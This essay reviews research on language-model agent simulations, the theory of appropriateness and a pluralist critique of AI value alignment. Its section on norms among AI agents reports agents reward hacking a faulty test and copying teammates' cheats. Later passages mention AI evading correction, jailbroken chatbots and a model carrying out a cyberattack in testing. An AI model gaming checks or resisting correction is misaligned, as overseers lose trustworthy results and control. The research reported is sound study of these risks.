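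Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, describe an Evaluationist project, a 2024 contest on cooperation with unfamiliar partners. It drew 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted agents. Every agent ran on the same small language model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so the teams could compete only on the code around it. The agents faced five kinds of situation:

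- choosing a pub with friends
- haggling over prices
- deciding whether to join a strike
- negotiating an alliance between two villages
- playing a series of games on a reality show

In "resident" scenarios, copies of the submitted agent formed the majority, which tested whether they could keep cooperating with a few outsiders present. In "visitor" scenarios, the submitted agent was in the minority and had to work out how the others behaved. The final scenarios were new to the contestants.

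The average score was 0.426 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only five agents clearly beat a baseline called the rational agent. Scores were lower in scenarios that called for persuasion, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour, and the lowest-scoring agents were especially weak at the last of these. Appropriateness depends on these skills, so the result is evidence against assuming that a language model will fit into any group it joins. It is weaker evidence of what language models can do now, because Gemma 2 was small even by 2024 standards and sometimes produced irrelevant text. Several contestants reported much better scores on the practice scenarios, which suggests that they had tuned their agents too closely to those scenarios.

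### What the simulations show about people

If A causes B in a simulation, Vezhnevets and colleagues treat this as a prediction that A causes B in real life. They rank the kinds of support such a prediction can have, using a hierarchy borrowed from evidence-based medicine. Evidence from real life ranks highest, followed by controlled experiments, observational data and agreement with existing theory. A simulation that only helps researchers decide what to study next can rely on weaker support than one that guides policy.

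The best test compares a simulation's predictions with human behaviour that could not have influenced the model. This is hard to arrange because language models are trained on so much published research. A model asked to play the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, has been trained on many papers about the game. Vezhnevets and colleagues also warn that researchers may end up studying stereotypes of a group instead of its members' lives.

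Paglieri, Cross, Cunningham and colleagues address part of this problem in *Persona Generators* (2026). They note that simulated people tend to give a narrow range of stereotyped, agreeable answers, and they used an automated search to improve the code that writes the characters' descriptions. On questionnaires not used in the search, the best version scored 0.82 for coverage of the range of possible answers, against 0.49 for a generator adapted from Concordia's default. It also matched real distributions of human traits better than methods designed to copy population statistics.

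Cross, Haber and Yamins (2025), in *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement*, used Concordia to repeat two experiments first run on people. In one, by Jordan and colleagues, a bystander sees a player with $10 give nothing to another player, and can pay $2 to take $6 from the selfish player. A newcomer then decides how much money to entrust to the bystander. The experimenter triples this sum, and the bystander chooses how much to return. Human newcomers entrusted more money to bystanders who had punished than to those who had not, and the punishers returned a larger share.

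The simplest agents, which ran on GPT-4o, could not reproduce this because all of them punished. When the researchers gave them different personalities, some did not punish, but the newcomers still ignored whether a partner was a punisher. This changed when the researchers added a component containing a question about what kind of person the partner was. The newcomers then sent 50% of their money to punishers and 41% to the others, compared with 62% and 45% in the human study. The amounts people sent varied far more, with a standard deviation of about 37 percentage points, compared with 13 for the agents.

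The other experiment, by Feinberg and colleagues, concerned gossip and exclusion. Groups of four decided how much to pay into a shared fund. In some rounds they could warn a player's future partners about that player, and in others they could also vote to exclude someone. The agents reproduced three of six human effects, and five when given a further component that asked for the best strategy to maximise long-term earnings. Leibo and colleagues can count this as one more goal in the agent's workspace, but the result gives little support to their theory, which does without maximisation, because the agents needed a prompt to maximise.

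Cross and colleagues added components until their simulation reproduced known results, and GPT-4o's training data probably included accounts of both experiments, which date from 2014 and 2016. Their new predictions would therefore be better evidence than the reproduced results if they were confirmed in people. In the simulation, 64.8% of bystanders punished when others would learn of it and 48.9% when nobody would. Discussion before each round also raised payments into the shared fund. The researchers left tests of both predictions with human participants for later studies.

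Comparisons with observational data give more mixed results. In *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations*, Tomašević, Cvetković and colleagues (2025) used a different platform to run 30 simulations of a technology forum, with agents meant to post what seemed appropriate. They compared these with 30 separate month-long periods on the real forum, Voat. The numbers of users and opening posts were similar, which is not very surprising because the researchers had set activity levels from other periods on the same forum. The simulated opening posts were much more toxic than the real ones, while the replies were less toxic. The same users also met again less often in the simulations, perhaps because the agents had no memory of their own.

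Even a close match to human behavior would not show that the simulation works as people do. Zhao, Pham and Vincent (2026), in *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, illustrate this objection with an example from the philosopher Carl Craver, in which two sticks with logarithmic scales can multiply numbers, although most people do not multiply that way. In their view, a simulation begins to explain something only when its makers state which parts represent which real causes, and it becomes more plausible as evidence supports that claim. They cite a review in which 22 of 35 papers relied mainly on "believability", meaning that human or AI judges found the output convincing.

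Cross and colleagues do better than this because they removed components to see which ones mattered. Their test shows which questions need to be in GPT-4o's prompt, but not whether people ask themselves similar questions.

Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, tried to isolate causes by adding one sentence at a time to agents' descriptions and comparing each run with a matched run that lacked the sentence. Of the 23 sentences tested, 12 clearly moved the outcome in the predicted direction. Even when a sentence had the predicted effect, the proposed explanation could be wrong. In a simulation of how cooperation spreads, some sentences changed behaviour in the first period, before the agents had seen what anyone else did. Different wordings of a dislike of inequality could also push the outcome in opposite directions. Concordia's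 components consist largely of such sentences, so a single successful wording is weak evidence about a human motive.

### Norms among AI agents

AI agents now also work in teams without standing in for anyone. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to study how cheating spreads in such teams. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test was faulty and correct code always failed it. They were told not to bypass the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not finish. Some cheated by writing code that gave the answer the faulty test expected. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in the grading to pass.

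In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. Agents in teams could read a record of their teammates' code, with each entry labelled accepted or rejected. Of those that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, where the code carried no labels, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Most of these experiments used a single OpenAI model, and rates of cheating differed greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

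Rejecting a cheat only partly stopped other agents from copying it. When the record added that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them also cheated. A warning from an honest teammate in the group chat worked better, but mainly if it came before the cheat was accepted. Among warned agents, 20% cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82% when the record showed it as accepted.

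In the theory of appropriateness, disapproval discourages an action and precedent encourages it. An agent that sees cheating rejected is exposed to both, and the theory leaves open which effect will be stronger. Agents copied rejected cheating less often than accepted cheating, but they still often copied it. Disapproval may therefore fail to sustain a norm if it also publicises the violation.

Vaid did not design the study to test this theory. The experiments drew on research into descriptive norms, which finds that people tend to do what they see others doing. In most of the experiments, the "rejected" label came from an automatic check that also rejected honest code for failing the faulty test, so agents had little reason to read the label as blame. The record also gave agents working code for passing a test that no honest solution could pass, and some may have copied it simply because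 it worked. A better test of the theory would tell agents that their team disapproves of cheating without showing them how to cheat.

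## The case against aligning AI to one set of values

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress*, argue against giving every AI system the same good values. Shared values are one possible remedy for agents that fit in with their group by copying a teammate's cheating, since the agents would then behave well in any group. The paper's full title compares progress to sewing a patchwork quilt, an image from the philosopher Richard Rorty, who contrasted it with getting a clearer view of some deep truth. Cunningham is the third of six authors, five of whom list Google DeepMind as an affiliation. They state that their opinions do not represent those of the company as a whole or its safety researchers.

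Leibo and colleagues challenge an assumption they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence. It holds that rational agents would eventually agree on one ethics if they had enough time, information and reasoning ability, and were free from bias and coercion. They think that much writing on alignment relies on this assumption, often implicitly. They call it an axiom because they suspect that one can drop it and keep the rest of AI safety, much as mathematicians can replace Euclid's parallel postulate and get a different but consistent geometry.

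Leibo and colleagues link the axiom to "mistake theory", a term from the blogger Scott Alexander. Mistake theorists think people disagree because someone has made an error that better reasoning would correct, while conflict theorists think people disagree because their interests and values differ. Leibo and colleagues side with conflict theory, although they put less weight than Alexander does on powerful groups coercing weaker ones.

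### Four premises

The first premise is that disagreement persists. Leibo and colleagues cite research suggesting that some disputes continue even when people have more education, information and time to think. Christians believe that each person has a soul, for instance, and Buddhists deny it. People also disagree about whether a fair division gives everyone the same share or gives more to those with the greatest need, effort or rank. These disagreements matter to anyone building AI for people as they are now, though they don't refute the axiom, which concerns ideal conditions that no society has reached.

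People also differ about what would settle a dispute. Some communities trust repeated experiments, and others trust logical deduction, sacred texts, the wisdom of elders or a consensus reached through discussion. Leibo and colleagues call these standards epistemic norms and extend the idea to alignment research itself, parts of which depend on long chains of hypothetical steps. An outsider who cannot check such a chain sees only that some people accept it, and has reason to be wary because wishful thinking can go unnoticed in a long argument.

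This explains why good arguments often fail to persuade, but a method can be reliable even when few people trust it. Leibo and colleagues say they will not assume that people will converge on any question, including questions of fact. Elsewhere in the paper, they take the more defensible view that better information might resolve some disagreements.

Their third premise is that people cannot easily tell which of their own norms are essential. A community may punish breaches of vital and pointless rules in the same way, so the two kinds of rule feel alike to its members. Most of the evidence comes from traditional technology, whose users often do not know why it works, as with the Hadza bow makers. In the 2024 theory paper, Leibo and colleagues describe how a group might avoid poisonous plants because it considers them sacred.

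Some older research challenges this view. The psychologist Elliot Turiel concluded that children everywhere develop a concern with harm and equality. Leibo and colleagues dismiss this in a footnote, saying that it does not fit data from other cultures. Even if they are right, their premise is about what people can tell from inside one culture, and researchers who compare many cultures have more evidence.

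The fourth premise uses the political philosopher Michael Walzer's distinction between thick and thin morality. Thick morality is a culture's detailed moral code, including its ideas of honour, duty or piety. Thin morality is the few abstract principles, such as preventing harm, that supposedly hold across cultures. Leibo and colleagues argue that anyone who writes thin principles into a machine also brings in a particular thick morality. For example, an engineer who tells an AI system to divide things fairly still has to choose between equality, need, effort and rank. But even a vague principle can rule out some conduct, however people interpret it. Leibo and colleagues themselves note that many people condemn war crimes, although the researchers see this condemnation as a product of history that people defend for practical reasons.

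They conclude from these premises that designers should ask how people can live together instead of how to align AI with human values. In their view, courts, legislatures and habits of compromise hold societies together by containing unresolved disputes. People may accept an unwelcome court ruling because they think the process was valid, or obey a law they dislike because the state enforces it. They think AI should likewise help manage conflict, and that building a single moral vision into it risks coercing everyone who rejects that vision.

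### The case for coherent extrapolated volition

The main proposal they oppose is coherent extrapolated volition. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) suggested that a superintelligent AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wish to be. The proposal was never meant for chatbots. Arbital's encyclopedia entry *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* reserves it for an extremely advanced AI whose builders are very sure they can align it to complicated goals.

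Alignment researchers have apparently not published a full reply to the quilt paper, but earlier accounts of coherent extrapolated volition suggest one. Alignment Forum's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* quotes Yudkowsky explaining that "coherent" does not mean people's extrapolated wishes will necessarily agree. The AI should act only where they do and keep options open elsewhere. Arbital's example is that nearly everyone might object to being turned into paperclips, whatever else they disagreed about. The proposal therefore needs only some overlap in what people would want, which is much less than a single ethics. The quilt paper quotes Yudkowsky's definition but leaves out the words immediately after it, which set this limit. The 2024 paper includes them.

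Extrapolation also offers some protection against the moral errors of the AI's makers. If a slave-owning society had built a powerful AI to uphold its norms, the AI might have kept slavery going indefinitely, whereas one built to follow what people would want after fuller reflection might not have. The proposal is also not meant to favour whoever builds the AI first. In one of Yudkowsky's thought experiments, religious fundamentalists are about to finish a superintelligent AI when they consider that an atheist might have built it instead. They and the atheist eventually agree that neither side should use the AI to impose its own morality.

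Leibo and colleagues could answer with the third premise. Someone would have to decide how to extrapolate people's wishes and what counts as agreement, and that person could easily mistake a local value for a universal one. People from another culture might then see the programmers' own values in the result. This is a serious obstacle to building such an AI, but it does not show that no overlap exists.

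Someone who believes in objective moral truth could be more optimistic. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that if moral truths are real in the way mathematical truths are, humans and AI have a decent chance of agreeing on values, though it leaves open how either would discover those truths. Leibo and colleagues regard morality as a human invention. They do not try to prove this, but argue that their assumptions are more useful. Leibo defends the theory of appropriateness on LessWrong by the same standard.

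### Pluralistic alignment

Some alignment researchers start from the fact that values differ. Sorensen and colleagues (2024) call their approach pluralistic alignment and distinguish several ways for a model to reflect these differences. An "Overton" model presents a range of acceptable views, a steerable model adopts the perspective a user asks for, and a distributional model gives answers that match the spread of opinion in a population. In a related project by Tessler and colleagues, a language model drafts a statement of a group's position and revises it as members criticise it.

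In the 2024 paper, Leibo and colleagues object that most of this research tries to make one AI represent many views. They would prefer many AI systems under different authorities, so that people can choose one that suits them. They also care less about combining everyone's preferences than about whether people accept how a decision was made. In practice, one steerable model that serves two communities could behave much like two separate models, so the approaches differ mainly over who does the steering.

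*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) raises a problem for both approaches. It argues that pluralism requires disagreement to stay visible, and that a chatbot hides disagreement when it echoes whatever the user believes. A community that trains an assistant to share its outlook could easily end up with such a chatbot.

### Two assistants built on one model

The quilt paper proposes four design principles: contextual grounding, community customisation, continual adaptation and polycentric governance. For example, a comedy-writing assistant and a kindergarten assistant might run on the same language model. The model can swear in both roles, but it should do so only as the comedy assistant.

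Contextual grounding means giving the model information about its setting. A chatbot often receives only the text a user types, so its makers design it to behave acceptably in the strictest setting. Leibo and colleagues think this is why chatbots so often sound like corporate helplines. A model told that it is running in the comedy app can offer a crude joke, because the user chose that app. Information about a user's age or location would also help, but collecting it raises privacy problems, especially in a kindergarten. Leibo and colleagues suggest partial remedies, such as processing data on the user's device.

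Community customisation lets comedians and teachers shape their own assistants. They can put an explicit norm, such as a ban on obscenity, into the instructions the model receives before each conversation. Implicit norms are harder to convey and usually require further training. A comedy app might need two versions, one for a religiously conservative country and one for a more liberal one.

Continual adaptation would change who decides what the model learns. At present, companies mostly train their models centrally. They pay raters to compare answers, then use reinforcement learning to make the model produce more answers like the ones raters prefer. Leibo and colleagues point out that a company can have raters apply its criteria instead of their own preferences, much as a judge instructs a jury, and the model then learns the company's standard. Under continual adaptation, each assistant would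 keep learning from its own users' approval and disapproval. A comedian who dislikes a joke might press a "dislike" button, complain, or abandon the conversation.

Learning from users has its own risks. In 2016, users coordinated to teach a chatbot called Tay to use offensive language. Leibo and colleagues recommend checking whose feedback is trustworthy and testing new norms before they take effect. They also expect some users to let others do the work of correcting a shared assistant. In the kindergarten, many users may be small children, who might well reward rude words. Teachers and parents would need the final say, so someone must decide whose feedback counts before the assistant starts learning.

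Polycentric governance divides such decisions among several overlapping centres of authority. A comedian could adjust the assistant's tone, and the app's developer could set limits for everyone who uses it. The company that supplies the underlying model could block dangerous requests in both apps, and a government could regulate them all. Leibo and colleagues take the idea from Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources such as irrigation systems.

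### Rights and duties for AI

In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (October 2025), Leibo, Vezhnevets, Cunningham and Stanley Bileschi apply this approach to AI's legal and moral status. They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a community confers and can divide up as needed. Under maritime law, for example, a court can seize a ship and sell it to pay for damage when the owner is out of reach. A court might similarly seize the funds of an AI agent that earned enough to pay for its own servers and kept running after its owner died.

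Rights can follow the same pattern. In 2017, New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person, recognising it as an ancestor of the local Māori people. Leibo and colleagues imagine a family that comes to feel similar duties towards an AI that has preserved the memories of the family's late matriarch. Neither case requires anyone to decide whether the river or the AI is conscious.

The approach suits liability better than rights. If personhood depends entirely on recognition, a being that nobody recognises has no rights, however much it suffers. Leibo and colleagues mention that Aristotle did not regard women or slaves as legal persons, but their account gives no independent reason for calling that exclusion, or other unjust norms, wrong.

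### Objections and replies

This is one form of the charge of relativism. Leibo and colleagues reject the charge, replying that although norms vary, researchers can rigorously study how well courts, negotiation and other institutions contain conflict. However, wanting to contain conflict is itself a value, and an unjust society can be stable. The quilt paper's list of what keeps societies stable includes coercion and the self-interest of the powerful. Leibo and colleagues also aim for "collective flourishing", meaning that people cooperate, adapt and innovate together, but communities may disagree about what flourishing is and who should share in it.

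The approach also needs someone to limit what a community can teach its AI. In the 2024 paper, Leibo and colleagues discuss an extremist social network that instructs its chatbot to deny the Holocaust. They say that no single rule can determine when the supplier of the underlying model should step in, and they suggest involving the affected communities in drawing up a policy. They still want the supplier to maintain basic safety and ethical safeguards for every app. These safeguards would be a small set of values imposed on everyone, so the approach limits central control but does not eliminate it. If the fourth premise is right, the safeguards would also reflect someone's thick morality.

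Many alignment researchers would answer that preventing human extinction is a goal everyone can share. Leibo and colleagues disagree in the 2024 paper, arguing that the real dispute is about how to spend resources now. Some people would rather spend them on caring for the sick or protecting what they hold sacred. The quilt paper accepts that the goal may be more important than any other but says that any concrete plan requires choosing which sacrifices are acceptable and which aspects of human life must survive. Countries may also hesitate to act first, or rely on others to pay for safety.

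These are real obstacles to collective action, but they do not show that people reject the goal. Residents who all want protection from floods can still argue for years about who should pay for a barrier. Avoiding extinction could be one of the few points on which people's extrapolated wishes agree, even if they never agree on how to fund it.

A very capable AI might manipulate or ignore the feedback meant to correct it. Leibo and colleagues reply that people should build decentralised feedback systems that grow stronger when someone tries to manipulate them. They expect some AIs and people to seek power, and they want institutions that stop any one of them, or any coalition, from gaining too much. This describes what a solution must achieve, but not how to build it. Human institutions work partly because even powerful people depend on others and can lose their positions. An AI that no longer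 depended on anyone would have little reason to respond to disapproval. The approach therefore still needs AI systems that accept correction, which is one of the things alignment researchers are trying to build.

### Whether AI systems understand what people mean

In the 2024 paper, Leibo and colleagues also argue that advances in technology have made an older fear about AI outdated. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues described a cleaning robot that should throw away sweet wrappers but keep a stray mobile phone. Researchers then expected to train such a robot by reinforcement learning, and nobody knew how to write a reward that covered all the common sense it would need. Leibo and colleagues point out that a language model can already make such distinctions, so its user can tell it to behave as a human cleaner would. They therefore consider it unrealistic to compare AI to King Midas, who got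 exactly what he wished for and regretted it. They expect failures to look more like an actor forgetting a part, as when users trick a chatbot into dropping its rules.

Leibo and colleagues are right about the robot, but their argument relies partly on how developers trained models at the time. They wrote that the most powerful systems had learned by imitating human language, not through reinforcement learning. Developers have since used reinforcement learning much more, for example by rewarding models for solving programming problems that a computer can check. Such a reward can lead a model to pass the check instead of doing the work properly, even if the model understands the difference. Many of Vaid's agents cheated on the faulty test despite their instructions.

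In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that a model had carried out a cyberattack in testing, although it often described such an attack as harmful when asked. This was probably not a misunderstanding. The theory of appropriateness suggests that the model may have acted as people sometimes do when they state an explicit norm but follow a conflicting implicit one. If AI systems do this, users who correct only what an assistant says may have little effect on what it does.
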